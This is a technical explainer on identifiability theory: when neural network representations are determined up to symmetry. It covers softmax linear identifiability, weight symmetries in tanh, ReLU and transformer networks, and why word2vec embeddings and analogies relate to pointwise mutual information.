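# Identifiability theory and when learned representations are unique up to symmetry

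## What does it mean for data to determine a representation?

Identifiability theory is the part of statistics that studies what data can determine about a model and what remains undetermined however much data there is. In machine learning, its main subject is the representation, which is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, on the way to its answer. Researchers study these lists to find out what a network has learned, and often compare them between networks. Both tasks are difficult because two networks can give identical answers to every input and still compute different lists, in which case the answers give no reason to prefer either list. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiability theory as characterising the transformations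 of a representation that leave the model's output distribution unchanged. The set of all such transformations is the model's indeterminacy.

### From parameters to representations

The idea is older than neural networks. A statistical model is a set of probability distributions, each with a label called a parameter, usually written θ. The bell curves form such a model, and the label of each curve is its mean and variance. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different labels always belong to different distributions:

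p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ = θ′.

Bell curves pass this test because anyone with unlimited draws from one could work out its mean and variance exactly. Suppose instead that each measurement is the sum of two unknown quantities, a and b, plus noise, and a statistician wants to know both. The values a = 2 and b = 3 produce the same distribution of measurements as a = 1 and b = 4, so more data will improve the estimate of the sum but can't determine a and b separately.

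Neural networks almost always fail the classical test. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give a simple reason: swap two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, and the parameters have changed while the network computes the same function. They therefore give up on the parameters and turn to the function f that maps an input x to its representation f(x). They also ask for less than equality. Two models with the same output distribution need only have representations that some allowed transformation h turns into one another:

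p = p′ implies f(x) = h(f′(x)) for every input x.

A theorem of this kind must specify the class of allowed transformations in advance, and the model is then identifiable "up to" that class. For example, a program that draws pictures could store each colour as amounts of red, green and blue, or as hue, saturation and brightness. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that both produce identical images, so nobody could tell from the images which description the program used. In the theory, such descriptions belong to one equivalence class, and the goal is to recover that class.

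In *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) call identifiability strong when the class has a single member and weak otherwise. Weak identifiability is often enough, because if a task gives the same result for every member of the class, it doesn't matter which one training produced.

### The softmax form

Many of the theorems concern models that share a particular last step. The model computes a vector f(x) for the input, called the embedding, and holds a vector g(y) for each possible output y, called the unembedding. The dot product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, is the score of that output (practitioners say "logit"). The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

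p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The function f is everything in the network up to the output layer, and g is a lookup table with one vector per token. Roeder and colleagues show that the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT fit this form, as do ordinary image classifiers and some methods that learn from unlabelled images. The functions f and g can be arbitrarily complicated. The form only requires that their outputs be combined through a dot product, which causes the indeterminacy.

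For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of three words, and the embedding of some text is f(x) = (1, 2). Now choose an invertible matrix A, for instance the one that sends (a, b) to (2a + b, b). It moves the embedding to (4, 2). To compensate, apply the inverse transpose of A to every unembedding. This matrix, found by inverting A and then swapping its rows and columns, sends (a, b) to (a/2, b − a/2).

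| Next word | g(y) | Score with (1, 2) | New g(y) | Score with (4, 2) | Probability in both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.090 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0.245 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.665 |

All the vectors but one have changed, but every prediction is the same. This result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. The new score is (Af)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg, where ᵀ denotes the transpose, and the two matrices in the middle cancel, which leaves fᵀg. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) applies this algebra to the whole softmax formula, for any number of dimensions and any invertible A.

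The geometry does change, however. A second text's embedding, (2, −1), is at a right angle to the first, (1, 2), because their dot product is zero. The matrix A maps these embeddings to (3, −1) and (4, 2), which are 45 degrees apart. Someone who took the right angle to mean that the texts are unrelated would be relying on a property that the model's behaviour does not determine.

Adding the same vector c to every unembedding also leaves the probabilities unchanged. It shifts every score for the input x by the same amount, f(x)·c, and the softmax cancels a shift common to all outputs. Predictions therefore depend only on differences between unembeddings, which is why the theorems state their conditions in terms of differences.

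The example shows that the indeterminacy of a softmax model includes every invertible matrix. It is harder to show that it includes nothing else. Roeder and colleagues show this for models that meet a diversity condition, which requires the embeddings and the differences of unembeddings to span the whole representation space. This uniqueness up to an invertible matrix is called linear identifiability.

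### Four kinds of transformation

Identifiability theorems differ mostly in how tightly they determine the representation. Nearly all of them determine it up to one of four classes of transformation, and each class in the table contains the one above it.

| Kind | What it does to a representation | Example: (a, b) becomes | Freedom in m dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed permutation | Reorders the coordinates and may flip signs | (−b, a) | 2^m × m! cases |
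| Orthogonal | Rotates, possibly with a reflection | (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b) | m(m − 1)/2 free numbers |
| Invertible linear | Multiplies by any invertible matrix | (2a + b, b) | m² free numbers |
| Arbitrary invertible | Relabels points one-to-one, with any bending | (a, b + a²) | No finite number |

An identifiability theorem is stronger when it allows a narrower class of transformations. In two dimensions there are only eight signed permutations, so identifiability up to signed permutation nearly determines the representation. In a thousand dimensions, identifiability up to an orthogonal transformation leaves 499,500 numbers free, and linear identifiability leaves a million. Identifiability up to an arbitrary invertible map is weak, because two representations related by such a map distinguish the same inputs but may arrange them in space in unrelated ways.

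At best, data usually determine a representation up to a signed permutation. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) ask whether a network should record an object's horizontal position from left to right or from right to left. Neither this question nor the question of which coordinate should hold the position has a sensible answer. Some theorems also allow shifts by a constant or rescaling, which Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) include in a fuller version of this hierarchy in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

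The right class depends on what the representation is for. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings built so that each axis runs between two opposites, such as "bright" and "dark". Treating a rotated copy as equivalent would discard the meaning the designers gave each axis. The classes can also serve as a diagnostic. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses a similar nesting and reports networks whose functions overlap in single neurons but separate after a rotation.

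### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Suppose that a hundred training runs, each from a different random start, all arrive at the same representation. We would still need a separate argument to show that they have found something real about the data.

Nelson and colleagues give the two claims separate names. A model has statistical identifiability if separate runs reach the same representation, up to a stated class of transformations. It has structural identifiability if the representation they reach matches the latent factors, the unobserved variables from which the data arose. For a photograph these might be the position of an object and the direction of the light. The mixing function is the unknown process that turned them into pixels. Write u(x) for the true factors behind an input x, and let θ and θ′ be any two parameter settings that achieve the lowest possible expected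 loss. The definitions then read:

- statistical: ‖f_θ − h∘f_θ′‖ ≤ ε for some allowed h;
- structural: ‖h∘f_θ − u‖ ≤ ε for some allowed h.

The bars stand for the largest discrepancy over all inputs, apart from a set of probability zero, and h∘f means "compute f, then apply h". The match is exact when ε = 0. A positive ε gives near-identifiability, in which a bounded error remains after the transformation.

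A model's parameters can be statistically identifiable even when the model is wrong. Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. If the true curve is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line y = x − 1/6 uniquely minimizes the expected squared error. Every analyst with enough data will find this line, so its slope and intercept are statistically identifiable. But it predicts −1/6 at x = 0, where the true value is 0.

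Structural identifiability does imply statistical identifiability. If every run matches the truth up to, say, a rotation, then any two runs match each other up to a rotation. Structural identifiability is therefore the stronger property. Statistical results can often rely on assumptions about the model, whereas structural results need assumptions about the process that generated the data. Nelson and colleagues trace structural identifiability to econometrics, particularly a 1950 paper by Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl on whether only one structure within a model could have generated an observed distribution. That question presupposes that the model contains the true structure. Xi and Bloem-Reddy add that talk of recovering "true" factors commits a researcher to the philosophical position that the factors are objectively real. This is harmless for pixels from a graphics program but a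 large commitment for the "factors" behind a page of English text, so a structural theorem about text deserves less confidence.

### The best possible model, given unlimited data

The definitions above refer to models with the lowest possible expected loss, and no real training run is known to produce one. Two standard quantities help clarify what the theorems assume.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p. It is the sum over outcomes of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), which is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are the same. Cross-entropy is the average of −log q(y) when the outcomes come from p, and developers minimise it when they train a language model to predict text. It equals the divergence plus a constant that depends only on p. If the probabilities in the three-word example are the true ones, a model that gives each word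 a probability of one third has a cross-entropy of 1.10 (in natural logarithms). A perfect model has a cross-entropy of 0.83, which is the constant, so the first model's divergence is 0.27.

So training on cross-entropy pushes the divergence from the true distribution towards zero. If the data are unlimited, the optimiser finds the global minimum, and some setting of the network can express the true distribution, then every run ends with a divergence of zero. All runs then share one output distribution, and an identifiability theorem applies to them. All three conditions are idealisations. Reizinger and colleagues, who favour the theory, list its reliance on infinite data and full convergence among its main gaps, and note that it cannot distinguish a model that learns quickly from one that learns slowly. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that independently trained models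 almost never have exactly equal distributions, even with the same training data. How much of a theorem's conclusion holds for models whose distributions are only close is a separate mathematical problem, and the answer depends on how one measures closeness.

The theory's negative results are more robust than its positive ones. If we cannot distinguish a representation from its rotated copy with unlimited data, we cannot do so with a finite sample either. Something else, such as the starting weights or a penalty on large weights, may still favour one of them, but that choice reflects the training procedure and gives no information about the data.

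To test linear identifiability on real networks, researchers need a score that invertible linear maps don't change, such as one from canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Given two networks' representations of the same inputs, CCA finds a weighted sum of coordinates in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until no dimensions remain. The mean of these correlations is 1 when an invertible linear map connects the representations. The two models in the three-word example therefore score 1, even though their angles differ.

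CCA needs more test examples than the layer has neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that without them, any similarity score that shares CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps is uninformative. With 1,000 images and 2,000 neurons, such a map can in general turn any set of activations into any other, so the score is the same whether or not the networks have anything in common.

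## Which changes to a network's weights leave its behaviour unchanged?

The matrix A in the three-word example acts only on a model's last step. Weights in earlier layers can also change without affecting any output, and most of these changes alter what the hidden layers compute. A parameter symmetry is a rule for changing the weights that never changes the network's function.

### Swaps, sign flips and rescaling

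Consider a hidden layer that computes h = σ(W₁x + b₁), followed by an output y = W₂h + b₂. The matrices W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, the vectors b₁ and b₂ hold constants called biases, and σ is the activation function, a fixed curve that the layer applies to each coordinate separately. With tanh as the curve, one input and two hidden units, the network might compute

y = 3 tanh(2x + 1) − tanh(x).

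Writing the two terms in the other order swaps the hidden units and leaves y the same. For larger layers, a permutation matrix P reorders the rows of W₁ and b₁, and its transpose reorders the columns of W₂ to match. The output stays the same because Pσ(z) = σ(Pz), which *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) points out is true of any function that acts on each coordinate separately. A layer of n units has n! orderings, a number with 2,568 digits when n is 1,000. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) multiplies these counts across the hidden layers.

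The tanh function also satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so 3 tanh(2x + 1) equals −3 tanh(−2x − 1). Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights therefore leaves the output unchanged. Each unit can be flipped independently, so a layer of n units has 2ⁿ combinations of signs. A layer of three tanh units can also be ordered in 3! ways, which gives 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent settings.

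Most modern networks use other curves, and the most common in theoretical work is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). It allows rescaling by any positive number c, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), but it doesn't allow sign flips. Since c can be any positive number, a ReLU layer has infinitely many equivalent settings. For instance, 3·max(0, 2x + 1) and 1.5·max(0, 4x + 2) are the same function.

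The symmetries of a tanh network change its hidden representation by a signed permutation, the narrowest class in the earlier table. ReLU rescaling also stretches individual axes, so it can change the angles between representations.

### When these are the only symmetries

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a tanh network with one hidden layer has no other symmetries if it is irreducible, meaning that no smaller network computes the same function. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, describes this as one of the classical results that later work builds on.

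A short argument shows why the result holds for a single input t and an output that is a constant plus a sum of terms a·tanh(wt + b). Let t take complex values. Since tanh(z) is infinite at z = iπ(k + ½) for every whole number k, each hidden unit produces a vertical column of poles, points where its output is infinite. The column is at horizontal position −b/w, its poles are π/|w| apart, and each has strength a/w. Someone who knew the network's output exactly could read off these three quantities and solve for w, b and a, up to a reversal of all three signs, which gives the same column. If two columns share a horizontal position, the pole nearest the real axis belongs to the unit with the larger |w|, which can be subtracted first. The order of the units also remains unknown, because the columns have no order.

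Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, extended the result to tanh networks of any depth. Under generic conditions, the output function determines the number of layers and units and every weight and bias, up to swaps and sign flips. In an earlier version, Fefferman and Markel's (1993) *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, the conditions are that no weight or bias is zero, no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and the ratios of certain weights are not fractions with small denominators. These conditions exclude cases such as two identical units, where the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. Almost all weight settings meet the conditions, but a pruned network, in which many weights have been set to zero, does not. The theorem also assumes exact knowledge of the output at every input.

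Some ReLU networks have symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling. Each unit switches on where its weighted sum crosses zero, and the network's function has a fold there. First-layer folds are flat, while those of later layers bend where they cross earlier ones. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) review two results from 2020 based on these folds. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed that if every fold meets every fold of the neighbouring layers, and some regularity conditions hold, the folds determine the weights up to permutation and rescaling. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved that every architecture whose layers never widen has some weight settings with no further symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues proved the same for architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. In both cases, these settings occupy a positive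 volume of the weight space, but not all of it.

Networks outside that region can have what Grigsby and colleagues call hidden symmetries. For example, suppose a unit in the second hidden layer computes max(0, −h₁ − 2h₂ − 1). Its inputs h₁ and h₂ come from ReLUs and are never negative, so the unit always outputs zero, and small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. Similarly, if two units in adjacent layers are never active on the same input, the weight between them has no effect. Later layers can also discard differences between the outputs of earlier layers. Finally, if a layer's outputs all lie in a flat subspace, the fold of a unit in the next layer can tilt around that subspace without changing the unit's response.

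To estimate how common such symmetries are, the same researchers drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several small architectures. For each setting, they counted the independent ways in which small changes to the weights could alter the function, and took the maximum possible count as a sign that there were no hidden symmetries. With four layers, 25% of networks reached the maximum at width 5 and 66% at width 15. With six layers, 1% and 5% did at the same widths. These networks were tiny and untrained, and the method can underestimate the count, so the percentages are weak evidence about large trained models. Still, the share clearly fell with depth, which is evidence against the idea that a deep ReLU network's behaviour usually determines its weights.

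Examining adjacent layers in isolation does not reveal all of the ambiguity in a network's weights. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) constructed networks in which the function computed by each pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's weights, but the function computed by the whole network does not determine the network's weights. For three-layer networks with a bottleneck, they also described all the symmetries of generic weight settings and derived an efficient test of whether two settings compute the same function.

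### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, whose attention heads can be changed in many more ways than a ReLU layer without affecting behaviour. A head multiplies each token's vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query and by a matrix W_K to get a key. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one's query with the other's key. Tran, Bui and colleagues show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) that replacing W_Q with W_Q Uᵀ and W_K with W_K U⁻¹, for any invertible matrix U, leaves every score unchanged, because U cancels just as A did between embeddings and unembeddings. A separate invertible matrix cancels between the head's value and output weights, which determine what information the head copies and where it writes the result. By their account, these changes and reordering the heads are the only symmetries of a single attention layer, provided the weight matrices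 have full rank and no two heads compute the same scores. They know of no complete description of the symmetries of deep models.

Many recent models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. This puts a rotation between W_Q and W_K, so U cancels only if it commutes with that rotation. Tran and colleagues proved that the matrices that still cancel act on the coordinates in pairs, rotating and scaling each pair separately. For a head with 64 dimensions, this leaves 64 free numbers in the choice of U instead of 4,096. Rotary encoding doesn't restrict the equivalent changes to the value and output weights.

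The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Rotating it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged if every reading matrix undoes the rotation, every writing matrix applies it, and the normalisation steps allow it. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation preserves, but then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. Sweeney proved that if no two coordinates have the same gains, the only rotations and reflections that still leave each coordinate with its own gain are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and can flip their signs. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which rules out flipping only some of the signs.

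| Part of the model | Variant | Allowed changes | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys, m dimensions | No rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix | m² numbers |
| Queries and keys, m dimensions | Rotary encoding | Rotating and scaling each coordinate pair | m numbers |
| Residual stream, d dimensions | LayerNorm | Reordering, and one flip of all signs | 2 × d! cases |
| Residual stream, d dimensions | RMSNorm, distinct gains | Signed permutations | 2ᵈ × d! cases |
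| Residual stream, d dimensions | RMSNorm, gains moved into the weights | Any orthogonal matrix | d(d − 1)/2 numbers |

The last row describes a way around the limit. *QuaRot* (2024) first multiplies the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices, so RMSNorm only performs the division. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) does the same for LayerNorm and also moves the subtraction of the mean into the weights. The gains therefore restrict how the model can be written down, but its behaviour still doesn't fix the axes of the residual stream.

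Sweeney checked the discrete symmetries on seven models. Allowed relabellings changed the output scores by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error, while flipping signs independently in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, changed them by more than 100. He also relabelled the coordinates of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and then transferred a small fine-tuned add-on that classifies the sentiment of sentences. The add-on's accuracy stayed at 94% when he carried over both the order and the signs of the coordinates, but fell to 52%, no better than the model without it, when he carried over only the order.

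### One function, many hidden representations

The simplest network with this kind of freedom has no activation function and computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, with hidden representation h = W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible Q, changes h but not ŷ. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, described every pair of matrices that reaches the lowest training error. They compared the hidden layers using a representational similarity matrix, which contains the dot products between the hidden vectors of every pair of inputs. Rotating the hidden vectors leaves this matrix unchanged.

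Their example task links items to positions in a hierarchy. They found an optimal solution whose hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant when plotted. An observer can learn nothing about the hierarchy from the similarity matrix of these vectors, although the network solves the task perfectly. Conversely, two networks can have the same W₁, and hence the same hidden vectors, but compute different functions because their readouts W₂ differ.

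Braun and colleagues then asked what could favour hidden layers that do reflect the task. Good performance on new data can't, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to noise in the inputs can't either: the expected extra error is proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², the sum of the squared entries of the product. Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error grows with

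‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where the columns of X are the training inputs. Suppose each layer has a single weight, the input is 1 and the product of the weights must be 4. The weights 2 and 2 give a sum of 8, while 8 and 0.5 compute the same function but give 64.25. In larger networks, minimising the sum leaves one possible similarity matrix, which the training data determine, and narrows the indeterminacy of h from an invertible matrix to an orthogonal one.

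Minimising weight decay, a common training penalty on ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², would also select a single similarity matrix, but generally a different one unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. These results describe the solutions and don't prove that training reaches them. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits from small starting weights, and its hidden layer did become task-specific. They could still change the weights so that the hidden activations formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label on the training set.

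Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the analysis to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. The symmetries they catalogued change hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. For example, a unit with outgoing weights of zero appears in the representation but has no effect on the output. With enough such units, a ReLU network's similarity matrix can correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any chosen reference, provided the test inputs are few compared with the input dimensions. For ten test inputs, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough. Choosing the smallest weights removes the useless units and, under further conditions, leaves a unique similarity matrix in which features count in proportion to their contribution to the output.

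### Privileged bases

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or training procedure gives a special role. Activation functions create one because they don't commute with rotations. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by a quarter turn, we get (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The next layer can't undo this difference for all inputs. Bento and Seabra (2026) ran into this problem with transformers in *GaugeQuant*. They could merge a rotation of a head's value vectors into its weights without adding computation, but in the feed-forward layers, which use a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, they had to compute the rotation while the model ran. This gives a reason to examine single units in a feed-forward layer, but not single coordinates of a value vector.

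The optimiser can also favour particular axes. If we rotate a network's parameters, plain gradient descent takes correspondingly rotated steps and reaches a rotated copy of the same solution. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each coordinate's step by the recent typical size of that coordinate's gradient. If the first gradient is (3, 4), Adam's first step is parallel to (1, 1). In rotated axes where the same gradient is (5, 0), the first step is parallel to the gradient, so the two runs start in different directions even though the loss is the same function. Sweeney makes a related point about AdamW, a variant of Adam. AdamW's stored record of squared gradients has one entry per weight, so the record can be transformed to match a signed permutation of the coordinates but not a general rotation.

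Engineers who compress language models have found indirect evidence that trained axes are special. Rounding works badly when a few coordinates have extreme values. *QuaRot* spreads those values out with randomised rotations, which wouldn't help if the trained axes were no different from randomly chosen ones. This benefit doesn't show how much of the difference comes from Adam and how much from the architecture, including the normalisation gains.

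## What fixes the geometry of word embeddings?

A word embedding is a table that holds one vector for each word in a vocabulary. Word2vec, the best-known program for making word embeddings, trains two tables, one of word vectors w and one of context vectors c. The training loss depends on these vectors only through the dot products w·c, so we can work out mathematically which features of the geometry come from the text and which are arbitrary.

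### From word pairs to a formula

The usual training method, skip-gram with negative sampling, moves a window along a text and records which words occur near each other. For every real pair, it makes k random pairs by drawing context words according to their frequency. The model learns to distinguish real pairs from random ones by giving each pair a probability σ(w·c) of being real, where w and c are the vectors for the word and its context word, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

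In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products minimise the loss. Let P(w,c) be the share of recorded pairs that combine word w with context c, and let P(w) and P(c) be the overall shares of each. Real copies of the pair turn up in proportion to P(w,c), and random copies in proportion to kP(w)P(c). With x = w·c, the pair therefore contributes

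L(x) = −P(w,c) log σ(x) − kP(w)P(c) log σ(−x).

The slope of log σ(x) is σ(−x), so the derivative of L is zero when

P(w,c) σ(−x) = kP(w)P(c) σ(x).

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, dividing and taking logarithms gives

w·c = log[P(w,c) / (P(w)P(c))] − log k = PMI(w,c) − log k.

L is convex, so this is its minimum. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, which linguists had used since 1990 to measure how strongly two words are associated. PMI is zero when a pair occurs as often as it would by chance, and log 2 when the pair occurs twice as often. A later argument about why image and text models converge also starts from this formula.

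The derivation treats each dot product as a separate unknown, which is valid only if the vectors have enough dimensions to produce any table of dot products.

### Too few dimensions, and pairs that never occur

Suppose a language has two words. The pair of each word with itself has probability 0.4, and the two mixed pairs have probability 0.1 each. Both words have frequency 0.5, so every pair would have probability 0.25 if the words occurred independently. With k = 1, the target matrix has log(0.4/0.25) = 0.470 on the diagonal and log(0.1/0.25) = −0.916 elsewhere.

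This matrix has eigenvalues 1.386, in the direction (1, −1), and −0.446, in the direction (1, 1). One-dimensional vectors can only produce a matrix with a single non-zero eigenvalue, so they can't fit it exactly. The fit with the smallest unweighted squared error keeps only the larger eigenvalue, which gives entries of plus or minus 0.693.

| Pair | Probability | PMI | Best unweighted fit | Best fit under word2vec's loss |
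|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same word | 0.4 | 0.470 | 0.693 | 0.619 |
| Different words | 0.1 | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.619 |

The unweighted fit misses every entry by 0.223. Under word2vec's own loss, an error on a frequent pair raises the loss more, because the curvature of L is proportional to P(w,c) + kP(w)P(c). The best one-dimensional solution is therefore off by 0.149 on the common pairs and by 0.297 on the rare ones. Levy and Goldberg describe training with too few dimensions as a weighted low-rank approximation of the PMI matrix. Real embeddings always have too few dimensions, with a few hundred for a vocabulary of many thousands. Computing the best weighted approximation is hard in general.

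Pairs that never occur cause a different problem, because when P(w,c) = 0 the first term of L vanishes and the loss keeps falling as the dot product goes to minus infinity, so no finite vectors are optimal. Replacing these infinite entries with zero puts the pairs in the wrong order, because two common words that occur together once get a negative score, while two that never do get zero. A common remedy is positive PMI, which replaces every negative entry with zero. On Wikipedia text with k = 1, Levy and Goldberg found that this cruder matrix came within 0.0001% of the lowest possible loss, while trained vectors with 1,000 dimensions were 7.4% above it.

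### One matrix, many pairs of tables

Even a perfect fit determines only the dot products between word and context vectors. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by A⁻ᵀ leaves these dot products unchanged, and the embeddings and unembeddings of a softmax model have the same freedom. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) shows that fixing K linearly independent context vectors in advance removes this freedom in K dimensions.

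In the two-word language, an exact two-dimensional solution has word vectors (0.833, 0.472) and (−0.833, 0.472), and context vectors (0.833, −0.472) and (−0.833, −0.472). If we triple the second coordinate of each word vector and divide the second coordinate of each context vector by three, every dot product between a word vector and a context vector stays the same. But the cosine similarity of the two word vectors changes from −0.51 to 0.49, which is one reason cosine similarity is unreliable.

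This freedom also affects benchmark scores. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, rescaled the axes of a published word2vec table, which leaves the loss unchanged if the context vectors are rescaled inversely. The table's rank correlation with human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.700 to 0.797. They chose the scales using the same test, so the new table isn't necessarily better, but some of the difference between two embeddings' scores may come from an arbitrary choice of scale.

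Several devices shrink the freedom to an orthogonal transformation:

- Using the same vectors for words and contexts. A must then equal A⁻ᵀ, so AᵀA = I, which is the definition of an orthogonal matrix.
- Requiring WWᵀ = I, where the columns of W are the word vectors. This is Carrington and colleagues' own proposal.
- Penalising the squared entries of both tables. For a given set of dot products, the penalty is smallest when WWᵀ = CCᵀ. If A leads from one such solution to another and M is the shared matrix, then (AᵀA)M(AᵀA) = M. When M is invertible, this forces AᵀA = I.

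Each has a drawback. The penalty also changes the dot products. Shared vectors can only produce matrices without negative eigenvalues, but *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) points out that the PMI matrices of typical texts have negative eigenvalues. The matrix of the two-word language, for example, has the eigenvalue −0.446, so shared vectors can't fit it in any number of dimensions.

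Levy and Goldberg avoided this problem with a symmetric factorisation, which splits the size of each eigenvalue equally between the tables and gives one table the minus signs, as in the exact solution above. This worked much better on semantic tasks than assigning the full size to the word table, though they had no theoretical reason for it.

### Explanations of word analogies

Word2vec became famous for arithmetic such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Applying an invertible matrix A to every embedding can change the angles between them, but an equation of this kind still holds, since king − man + woman = queen implies A(king − man + woman) = A(queen). The training text could therefore in principle determine such equations, and researchers have proposed several theories to derive them from pointwise mutual information (PMI).

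Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, began with a model of how text arises. A topic, represented by a unit vector t, drifts slowly, and each word appears with probability proportional to exp(t·v), where v is the word's vector. They assumed isotropy, meaning that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. The sum that normalises the probabilities is then nearly the same number Z for every topic. The probability of two neighbouring words is the average of exp(t·(v + v′))/Z² over topics. In d dimensions, t·(v + v′) is roughly Gaussian with variance ‖v + v′‖²/d, and this gives

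log P(w,w′) ≈ ‖v + v′‖²/2d − 2 log Z and log P(w) ≈ ‖v‖²/2d − log Z.

Subtracting the two single-word log-probabilities from the joint log-probability leaves PMI(w,w′) ≈ v·v′/d. This derivation works with few dimensions, whereas Levy and Goldberg's argument needs many to reach a similar formula.

For analogies, Arora and colleagues adopted a condition from earlier work that, for nearly every context word, the ratio of its probability near "king" to its probability near "queen" matches the ratio for "man" and "woman". The ratios are both high for "he" and both near 1 for "food". Taking logarithms gives one approximate linear equation per vocabulary word for the difference between the king and queen vectors. Because there are far more equations than coordinates, much of the error averages out, and the relative error shrinks by a factor of about √(d/n) for d dimensions and n words, or roughly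 fifteenfold for 300 dimensions and their vocabulary of 68,430. The error has to shrink because their dot products differed from the PMI values by 17% on average, which is enough to confuse the right answer with the runner-up.

Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that perfect isotropy would give the PMI matrix d equal eigenvalues, while the eigenvalues measured on Wikipedia vary widely. This counts against the model of text more than against the averaging argument, which only requires that no direction in the embedding be too weak. On that point, Arora and colleagues measured a smallest singular value about a third of the typical one. More basically, the averaging argument assumes the matching ratios and doesn't explain them.

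Allen and Hospedales needed no assumption about directions. For two words a and b and a context c, the definitions of conditional probability give the exact identity

PMI(a,c) + PMI(b,c) = log[P(c|a,b)/P(c)] − σ + τ.

Here σ measures how much a and b depend on each other when c is present, and τ measures how much they do so overall. We apply the identity to {queen, man} and to {king, woman}, and subtract one result from the other. If the two pairs occur in the same contexts, so that each "paraphrases" the other, the logarithms cancel. If the pairs also have similar internal dependence, the remaining terms cancel too, and the analogy holds between columns of the PMI matrix. It also holds for word vectors if reducing the number of dimensions roughly preserves addition. The shift by log k cancels because it appears twice on each side.

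The identity is sound, but Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, found that the paraphrases mostly don't exist. In a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia, only 16% of the required word pairs ever occurred together within a five-word window. For each pair that did, they ranked all pairs of common words by how closely their contexts matched that pair's. The pair that should have been its paraphrase had an average rank in the millions in 29 of 30 analogy categories. Counts of three words together are noisy in a sample this small, so the ranks may exaggerate the problem. Still, vectors trained on the same sample solved analogies at the expected rate, so an explanation of analogies has to hold for that sample too.

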